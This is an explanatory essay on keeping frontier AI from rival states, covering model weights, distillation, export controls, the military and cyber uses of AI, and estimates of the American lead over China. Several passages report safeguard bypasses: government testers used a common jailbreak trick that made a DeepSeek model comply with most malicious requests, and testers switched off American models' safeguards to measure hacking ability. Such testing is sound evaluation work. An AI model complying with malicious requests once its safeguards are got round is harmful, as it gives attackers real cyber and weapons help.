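# Keeping Advanced AI from Rival States, and Whether Several Owners Make a Country Safer

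## What can be kept from a rival, and who holds it now?

Many officials in Washington and executives at American AI companies argue that the United States and its allies must build the most capable artificial intelligence before anyone else does, and must keep it from rival states, above all China. This argument often comes with a second claim, that a country is safer when several independently owned companies hold such systems than when one organisation does. Richards and Arrington (2026) write in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* that advanced AI has gone from being commercial software to being something states view as a national asset. Li (2026) reports in *AI's new gatekeepers* that governments increasingly want a say in when the strongest systems are released and who may use them.

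Neither claim is easy to judge without knowing what there is to keep from a rival. An AI system consists of hardware, know-how, a very large file of model weights, and the answers the model gives. A rival who obtains one of these does not automatically have the others.

### What goes into a model and what comes out

The systems at issue are frontier models. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, uses the term for models that, when developed, match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. A model that was at the frontier two years ago is no longer there, because newer models have raised the standard.

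Building an advanced AI system takes chips, data, methods and people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. Developers first gather and clean a very large collection of examples, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run this data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model on smaller, selected sets of examples and reward it for good answers. This takes less computing power, or compute, but a great deal of human labour. Based on evidence from before December 2025, the resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

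A country short of chips can make up part of the shortage with better methods, whether its own or somebody else's. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved, about every eight months, the compute that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. At that rate, a result that took 80,000 chips would two years later take 10,000 chips running for the same length of time.

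The first product of all this is a file. A model consists of many connected nodes, and during training an algorithm keeps adjusting the strength of the connections between them. The file holds the final values, called the model weights. For a frontier model they fill terabytes of storage, and they are the product of everything the developer spent on chips, data and research. According to RAND, a thief who had the file would need only two more things to run the model. One is the architecture, meaning the structure of the model before training, which a thief might infer from the weights. The other is enough compute to produce answers, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) in 2024, against a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Those figures are old, but they show how much less it costs to run a model than to train one. They also cover only a single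 stream of answers, and a state that wanted to run a stolen model for a whole army or research establishment would still need many chips.

The other product is the answers, meaning the text, code or images that a model returns in response to a request. Most customers of the leading American companies get only these, while the model stays on its owner's or a partner's servers. This arrangement is known as hosted access. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reproduces an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said that no one outside the company and its partner Microsoft received the weights of its proprietary models.

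### Why holding the weights differs from receiving answers

Someone who has a model's weights can run it without restrictions, alter it for harmful ends, or study it to build a competitor, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains. Someone with hosted access can do only what the owner allows. The owner can record or refuse requests, check who the customer is, and close the account.

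A rival who had a model's file would not have to pass the checks that developers use to restrict access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are one underlying model. Anyone may use Fable 5.2, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that apply through a verification programme for cybersecurity or life-science work, and *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that it lacks those safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly limits unrestricted use of its models with strong hacking abilities to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Nobody could switch off the rival's copy either, whereas a hosted model can be withdrawn overnight,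 as earlier versions of Fable and Mythos were under a US government order in June 2026.

A model's answers can themselves contain information a government wants to protect. The Just Security article describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment. Each model gave information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled technical data under US arms rules. The testers asked directly, without trying to get round safeguards, but they built nothing from the answers, so the test doesn't show whether the information would have worked. It does show that guarding the weights is not enough on its own, particularly when users can lie about who they are and where they live.

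### How capability reaches a rival

A rival state or company can build a frontier model, steal one, use one through hosted access, copy some of its abilities by training another model on its answers, or download one that its owner has given away. A policy that closes one of these routes may leave the others open.

Building advanced AI requires chips, which a developer can buy where the law permits and smuggle where it does not. It can also rent them, and if the data centre is abroad, no hardware crosses a border. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers routinely do their pre-training on other companies' machines. Or a country can make its own chips. According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

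A rival can steal a model's weights or the methods used to develop it, and the two need different defences. Weights are a large file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, behind interfaces that let staff use the model without copying it. Methods are found in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that they can leak through a conversation or a screen that someone else can see. A thief who takes the weights gets one finished model, which loses its value as better models appear, while stolen methods also help with later models if the thief has the chips to use them. The weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them.

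Hosted access lets a rival use a model for as long as the owner consents or fails to notice who is using it. It also allows distillation, which means training one model (the "student") on the answers of another (the "teacher") so that it gains some of the teacher's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one, though they were refining existing models. Distillation can help a rival catch up even when the owner never releases the weights, but it cannot by itself carry the student past the best existing teacher. US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of using it on American models, although analysts cited in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) do not think it is the only explanation for China's progress.

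The last route is legal. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so the recipient ends up with what a thief would have had. Developers cannot recall a released model, users can strip its safeguards more easily, and nobody can monitor what they do with it. RAND concludes that guarding particular copies of a public model is pointless. Chinese companies are major developers of open-weight models, so much of the transfer by this route is out of China rather than into it. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai as having had unrestricted open weights since June 2026.

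Export controls are the main legal tool against several of these routes. They require a government licence before a technology goes to foreign buyers or users. Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on what is being sent, who receives it and where. In Just Security's example, technical information may go freely to a Canadian in Canada but not at all to a Russian in Russia. The Biden and Trump administrations have both restricted AI chip exports to China, and in January 2025 the Biden administration proposed extending controls to model weights.

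Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, the American regulation that defines "export", releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. The employer needs a licence if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's home country, according to the *Deemed Exports FAQs* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of these licences. The rule does not cover permanent residents or research that scientists ordinarily publish, according to BIS's *What is a deemed export?* The rule matters to AI companies because foreign nationals make up a substantial part of their technical staff and may work every day with internal models that do not yet have the safeguards of the public versions.

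### Who holds frontier models in December 2026

In the United States, the companies competing at the frontier are mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In a commentary, Gul also lists xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as American companies that build their own models, but does not count them among the leaders. The three leaders all sell hosted access and do not release the weights of their best models.

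China has many more developers, some with unusual origins. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and a number of smaller firms also maintain families of models. Gul sees dozens of companies producing competitive systems, and points to the success of Xiaomi and Meituan on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among models. That success is evidence of demand, which depends on price as well as ability, so it is not a ranking of capability. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one scale, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. In this debate, a "lead" means the time between the release of one country's best model and the release of another country's model of equal ability.

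Even that describes only what the companies have released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources are anonymous, and many of them are trying to influence what their employers do next. But there is public evidence for the general point, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. According to Mills, people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally.

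A foreign rival cannot query or distil a model that has no outside customers, so it can only get one by stealing it or building an equal. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers know particularly little about systems that companies use only internally. A government may therefore not know how large a lead it is protecting, or how well the company is protecting it.

### Two claims, and two meanings of "several"

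The most ambitious argument that the United States should keep advanced AI from rivals concerns a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority large enough to let one state dominate all its rivals. If AI can provide that advantage, it matters enormously which state gets it first. More modest arguments rest only on the claim that a hostile government would do more damage with better AI.

The claim that several owners are better than one concerns how a country divides frontier AI development among those it does not exclude. The alternative is a single project, in which one organisation does all the frontier development for a country or an alliance. People who prefer several companies usually have in mind something like Gul's remark that China has so many developers that there is "no single point of failure", so the country can keep competing even if one or two companies fail. This advantage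 depends on whether the companies are as independent as they look. One event can disable several supposedly independent suppliers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, if three suppliers all run their models in the same data centre, one power cut stops all three.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the other. A single, tightly secured project would keep rivals out but leave the country with one owner. If every American company published its weights, there would be owners everywhere and nobody would be shut out. Much American policy aims for several companies at home and no equal abroad.

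Discussions of the subject often use "multipolar" for two different situations in which several independent holders have frontier models. In one, the holders are companies within a single country, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are in the United States today. In the other, they are states, as they would be if China caught up and the American and Chinese governments each had access to their own frontier models. A government has legal power over all the companies on its territory. It can license and inspect them, and if one fails it can buy from another. It has no such power over another state, and an American agency that lost its supplier would be unlikely to turn to a Chinese military laboratory for a replacement. So an argument for having several companies with frontier models does not by itself support having several states with them.

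## Why would it matter which state gets advanced AI first?

The people who want the United States to reach advanced AI before China, and then to keep it from China, rarely spell out every step of their reasoning. Set out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI gives the state that controls it great military and political power.
2. A rival state, which in nearly every version means China, would use that power worse than the United States and its allies would.
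3. The state that gets there first gains an advantage it can use before others catch up.
4. The United States can keep that advantage at an acceptable cost.

The policy follows only if all four claims are true. Someone can agree that AI is powerful and that Beijing would misuse it, and still think the American lead is too short or the controls too easy to evade to matter. This section covers the claims about power and misuse, and later sections cover how long a lead lasts and what must be given up to keep it.

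### From *Situational Awareness* to two scenarios for 2028

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stark case that it matters which state gets advanced AI first in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human scientists. Aschenbrenner expected a state with billions of these artificial scientists to make decades of military progress in a few years.

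The chapter's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided munitions and sensors, and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Such a lead might even let a state find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces.

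The Gulf War shows what an army can do when it already has equipment decades ahead of its enemy's. It doesn't show that a year or two's lead in AI would produce such equipment, and the whole argument depends on that. Factories have to build the missiles and drones, and soldiers have to test them and train with them. Aschenbrenner concedes that "frictions" could slow this down, but thinks the advantage would be decisive anyway. The nuclear claim is the hardest to believe, since an attacker who missed even a few submarines could still lose cities. Dubach reviews the essay's forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

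In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (August 2025), the political scientist Arnold warned that China would gain a "strategic monopoly on global power" if it built advanced general AI first. Arnold proposed guarding the riskiest American models much as the United States guards its nuclear facilities.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) is less absolute. The company expects countries to keep competing, with no finish line, in four areas: building the most capable models, using them at home, selling them abroad, and staying politically stable while the economy changes. It considers the first the most important, but says a country could lose there and still come out ahead by doing better in the others.

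In Anthropic's first scenario, the US tightens its controls on chips and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Chinese companies sell only to a small group of autocracies. Defenders use the best models to shut Chinese hackers out of Western networks. More countries want to join the American side, which strengthens it, and the US gains leverage to bring China into agreements on AI and trade.

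In the second scenario, the US government does too little. Chinese companies keep distilling American models and using American chips, some smuggled and some in data centres abroad. China's models are slightly worse, but its government and industry adopt them faster. Chinese military hackers break into more of the world's critical infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

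Anthropic's introduction describes this second world as one where China catches up with America and even overtakes it, but in the scenario itself Chinese models are still a few months behind. Anthropic is therefore warning about a near-tie in which China makes better use of what it has, which is a different worry from Aschenbrenner's. The choice of scenarios also favours the company's policies, since it leaves out any in which Washington tightens controls and China catches up anyway, or in which an American government abuses its lead.

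### Cyber attack and defence

The best evidence that a few months can matter comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but decided not to release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that let attackers in. According to the launch text of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

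Project Glasswing gave the model to defenders first. Its twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, Apple, Google and Microsoft, got access, as did more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to the company's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

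Anthropic sells the model, so figures from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, are a useful check. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the organisation fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, against 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of them for a single release, Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. With the bugs it found for other releases, the model accounts for nearly three-quarters of the April total. Better models were only part of the reason for the increase, since Mozilla had also built software that made the models test each suspected bug before reporting it. But an attacker usually has to chain several bugs together to take over Firefox, and Mozilla doesn't generally check whether a given bug would work in a real attack.

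Anthropic argues in *2028* that if a Chinese company had built this model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Anyone can read the source code of Firefox or Linux, so a Chinese agency could have run the same search, kept the results secret and used the flaws, some of which had already gone unnoticed for decades, until somebody else found them.

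The advantage would have been temporary, though. Anthropic itself expected many companies to have equally capable models soon. A head start is most useful to those who can repair software quickly, but repairs were slow. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and 75 of them had a fix. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers were also so overloaded that they asked the company to slow down. Still, a repaired flaw stays repaired after a rival catches up, so even a short lead can give a defender a lasting benefit. That is a good reason to want the model first, but the benefit is much smaller than the dominance Aschenbrenner had in mind.

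### What armies are doing with it

Anthropic expects frontier AI to shape the military balance and argues that a government could deploy a new capability in weeks. As evidence that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) already shares this view, the company says the PLA uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyber attacks.

Public evidence of how China's military uses AI is patchy. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement notices. A dozen notices from PLA bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek. The state arms maker Norinco had shown a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could do combat-support work on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Beihang University had filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms choose how to act against small, slow aircraft. Researchers in Xi'an said their DeepSeek system assessed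 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the Xi'an claim or establish whether all the products existed, and a patent does not prove that a working weapon exists.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation that revealed more notices. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), one notice from July was for DeepSeek in a cyber training facility, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another, from January, was for servers for a command system that would work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A third was for four Chinese model families to run on a military network with no internet connection. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

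The notices show that the PLA wants these models, but also that it is seeking commercial models that trail the American frontier, some for routine jobs such as writing medical records. This supports the claim that AI is militarily valuable, but it makes being first look less important, since a rival a few months behind can evidently still equip its forces. American companies have also helped unintentionally. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) cites more than 80 papers and patents as evidence that Chinese military researchers trained their own systems on the answers of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

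### Repression without enforcers

Dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders. Police must make arrests and censors must read letters, and if enough of them refuse, the regime may fall. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit. The company points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to watch people on a scale that human staff could not manage alone. Aschenbrenner went further and imagined robot police who obey one leader perfectly, and AI systems that check every citizen for disloyalty. A ruler with those tools would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising, and might stay in power indefinitely.

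AI surveillance already exists, and better models would make it cheaper. A language model can read everyone's messages, while human censors have to choose which ones to read. AI enforcement is still conjecture, because for now it takes people to make arrests.

It is less clear how any of this depends on which state gets advanced AI first. A government can watch its own citizens with a year-old model, and an American lead wouldn't take away China's existing models. At most, it would delay improvements to the system of repression already operating inside China. The lead could matter abroad, though. Anthropic says China's exports of surveillance technology have already helped other autocrats stifle dissent, and China would have more to sell them if it had the best systems.

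### Faster research, and the power to set rules

Advanced AI may also speed up work on other technologies. Anthropic expects it to accelerate research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so a country ahead in AI would move ahead in those fields too. Aschenbrenner expected economic growth of tens of percent a year, and robot factories that could make enough weapons to overwhelm an opponent by quantity alone.

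AI has already produced important mathematics, but unlike mathematics, a new battery or missile requires mines and assembly lines. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, point out that China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths and leads in batteries, power generation and industrial robots. If American AI designs a better motor, China may well be the country that can build it in quantity. The country with the best models probably does have a research advantage, but it won't necessarily gain the most from that advantage.

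Anthropic's last argument is that the values of whoever builds the best AI, whether democracies or autocracies, will shape the rules for how the world uses it. Some of this influence is direct, since a developer decides what its model will refuse to do and who may have an account. Some comes from dependence, because a country that has built its hospitals and ministries around a foreign supplier's models will find it hard to ignore that supplier's government. The chairmen of the two House committees fear this kind of dependence on China. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread through rural America because it was cheap and worked, and later cost billions of dollars to remove.

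Huawei won those customers on price, however, and in Anthropic's own second scenario China gains influence with second-rate models. Singapore has already built its national model on Alibaba's Qwen, as Graylin and Rosenwasser note. Beijing is also trying to write the rules itself. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* describes a speech in which President Xi Jinping called for a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance. Having the best model surely helps a state set rules, but having a popular one may help more.

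### Does a lead buy time for caution?

A separate argument concerns AI that doesn't work as intended, and it could persuade someone who cares little about competition between states. If developers build systems they can't reliably control, they may need to stop and fix the problem. A country that is far ahead has time to do this, but one that is barely ahead will be afraid to stop.

Aschenbrenner argues that with a two-year lead, the United States could delay by six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power from making models stronger to making them safe, but that a two-month lead would leave it no margin. He also dismisses a safety treaty between near-equals as fanciful, because each side could gain so much by cheating. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. Anthropic also thinks safety talks go best when America is well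 ahead. It adds that when Chinese companies are close behind, companies on both sides feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The DeepSeek model is old and the tester belongs to the rival government, but Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from April 2026 that found a similar gap on weapons questions for a model from Moonshot AI.

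A lead over China makes it easier for a country to be cautious, but somebody still has to choose caution, and the American companies are also racing one another. A two-year lead over China would not put Anthropic any further ahead of OpenAI or Google. The best reply is that a government with a comfortable lead could make all its companies slow down together without worrying about Beijing. It could, but President Trump's response to a proposed slowdown in September 2026 is not encouraging. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a global slowdown. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Trump played down the idea, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He was using the lead as a reason to keep going. Supporters of the argument can answer that the American lead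 is still months long and that a two-year lead would feel different, but this is untested because nobody has had a lead that long.

### Would China use it worse?

Much of the case for an American lead assumes that American control would stay benign. Aschenbrenner wrote that anyone who held such power would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition, and his answer was to trust the American constitutional tradition.

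That tradition is already under some strain. *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jang, 2026), an article from Fudan University in Shanghai, recounts how Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and how the government then told agencies to phase out the company's products. Those uses are close to the ones Anthropic and Aschenbrenner fear from China. A defender of the argument would reply that Anthropic refused publicly and stayed in business, which a Chinese company could hardly count on. The United States also has courts, a free press and elections, and the premise is only that China would be worse.

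That reply seems right as a comparison of the two governments today, but it gets weaker as AI gives a government more power. Courts and elections restrain a government partly because officials and soldiers obey court rulings and accept election results. If AI can free a Chinese ruler from depending on human enforcers, it can do the same for an American one. The comparison also matters less to people in other countries, who vote for neither government.

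Chinese officials reject the accusation, and the Commerce Ministry has in turn accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on AI. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, the Foreign Ministry says that China "opposes drawing lines along ideological difference and conducting technological blockade" and wants developing countries to share in the benefits of AI. Asked separately about China's role in Asia, Lin denied that a great power must seek supremacy. In April, according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026), the ministry called American accusations about the intellectual property of AI laboratories "utterly groundless". After Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", the ministry complained of fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold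 War playbook".

Statements like these don't establish what Beijing would do with a lead, just as Washington's assurances don't establish what the United States would do. A promise to share technology with poorer countries also doesn't address the most specific charge, which is about Xinjiang. But the complaint about monopoly has some merit. In Anthropic's first scenario, every leading AI company is American and China is a year or more behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Castillo and Chan that each side wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokehold over it. Chinese planners may fear an American lead for the same reasons Americans fear a Chinese one.

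The people making the American case often stand to gain from it. Anthropic asks Washington to restrict its Chinese competitors' chips, punish them for distilling its models and promote American AI abroad, all of which would help its business. Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for general AI alongside *Situational Awareness*, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Nvidia has an interest on the other side because it sells chips, and a spokesman told Reuters that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military. These interests don't make the claims false, but they are a reason to put more weight on what outsiders have counted, such as Mozilla's bugs, than on a company's forecast that it could be two years ahead if the government helped.

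Graylin and Rosenwasser question whether China is racing at all. When Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its own AI companies from buying it, although it was better than any Chinese chip they could get. They argue that a country racing to build the most capable AI would have taken the better chip. They add that China already makes developers pass a security assessment before offering a model to the public, and that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. These reviews also enforce political censorship, and a model that passes one can evidently still help with malicious requests, but Beijing has chosen to accept the delay they cause.

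Beijing may also have made the H200 decision to give up some capability now so that American controls can't hurt it later, which is how a government would behave if it expected a long contest. Chinese companies, at any rate, are eager for American chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting them "huge, really huge". And if advanced AI is as powerful as proponents of the argument suppose, China would be just as dangerous if it got there slowly. But the decision does undercut the excuse that American companies cannot slow down because China never will. Amodei was still making that point at the World Economic Forum, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, but by June 2026 he had come to support mandatory testing before release, with government power to block unsafe models.

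## How large is the American lead, and what is a lead worth?

A lead is useful to a country only if it lasts long enough to use. Estimates published in 2026 put the American lead over China between zero and nine months. They differ partly because of who made them, but more because of what the estimators tested and how they converted scores into time.

### Turning scores into months

The longest-running estimate comes from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months on its index since 2023. For each day, the researchers took the best Chinese model available and identified the last date when the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. The analysis covers models up to December 2025.

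Later scores from Epoch AI allow a similar calculation for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. It scored 157.3. The American frontier passed that level between 5 February, when OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2, and 5 March, when GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6. So Kimi K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind.

That is much shorter than the 14-month lag of May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4, but the gap in ability was probably smaller in 2024. DeepSeek-V2, the best Chinese model that month, was only three points behind the best American model, while Kimi K3 was five points behind. American models had barely improved in the year after GPT-4, so a gap of only three points meant a long lag. Since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason before answering came out, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the older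 kind of model. The lag in months depends on how fast the leader is improving as well as how far behind the follower is, so a shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that China is getting closer.

A separate Epoch AI estimate compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is almost a comparison of the two countries, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Between January and late May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. Those figures don't fit together well, because at 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI likens the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

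The four-month figure is low because the researchers used a lenient rule for deciding when an open-weight model had caught up with an older closed one. Every score is uncertain, so they refitted the index many times on resampled test results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the refits. This is a reasonable way to check whether the older model is demonstrably better, but it gives the open-weight model the benefit of the doubt. When the researchers required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Six or seven months is therefore the better figure for that period, and Epoch AI thinks its method may still understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions.

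### What the government testers found

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. CAISI used nine tests in five fields: computer security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The questions in two of the tests were not public.

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting the five fields equally. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model tested, scored 1,260. This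 gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were more than ten times as high as DeepSeek's.

Most of the difference was in a few fields. On a non-public test of translating programs between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent. On hacking exercises, they scored 71 and 32 percent. The two models were nearly level in competition mathematics.

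DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI replied that it had committed to its tests before seeing how the models did, whereas DeepSeek had chosen which results to report. Committing in advance guards against picking favourable tests, although outsiders cannot check the tests that are not public. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI had a political agenda, and CAISI does belong to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. The article's factual objection was that CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing, while an index by Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, shows it staying roughly the same.

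Epoch AI's scores support CAISI's estimate of the lag in April. They put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5, which was eight months old by then, at 150. Two separate organisations using different tests thus matched V4 Pro with the same earlier American model. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored 151 on Epoch AI's index, the highest of any Chinese model. Using it as the comparison shortens the lag by about two months.

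A short lead has its clearest use in computer security. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so China seemed to be catching up.

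The British and American testers then tried Kimi K3 together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, with credit for partial progress. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. The most serious result is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. The American models achieved this with 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 with none. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

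These results are preliminary and cover only a few tests. The testers also had to switch off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the results compare what the two countries' developers have built rather than what their customers can do with it. An ordinary user of an American model would run into safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

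The two cyber findings can both be true. AISI's four-month gap is counted from February 2026, when American companies released models as good as GLM-5.2. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever seen. A Chinese model could therefore match the February models in June and still be very far behind the April ones.

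### Why the estimates disagree

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous commentator's analysis of Kimi K3, distinguishes two questions here. One can ask how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, or how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. Nearly every published lag answers the first question, because the second needs a forecast. Yet a government deciding how long it has to repair its software needs the second answer. Extending the trends of July 2026, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview around March 2027, which would be 11 months after Anthropic announced it. That is about twice the backward-looking lag. It assumes that Chinese progress continues at its old rate, and one unusually good model would upset it.

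The choice of tests matters even more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline partly on tests by Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' work. Kimi K3 beat every American rival there at building the visible parts of web pages. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. More than half of that index consists of short coding problems and tasks that a model does by itself with software tools. In research-level mathematics, however, Kimi K3 was worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Moonshot had published 35 results of its own, 24 of them on images or on work with software tools and none on hacking, biology or serious mathematics.

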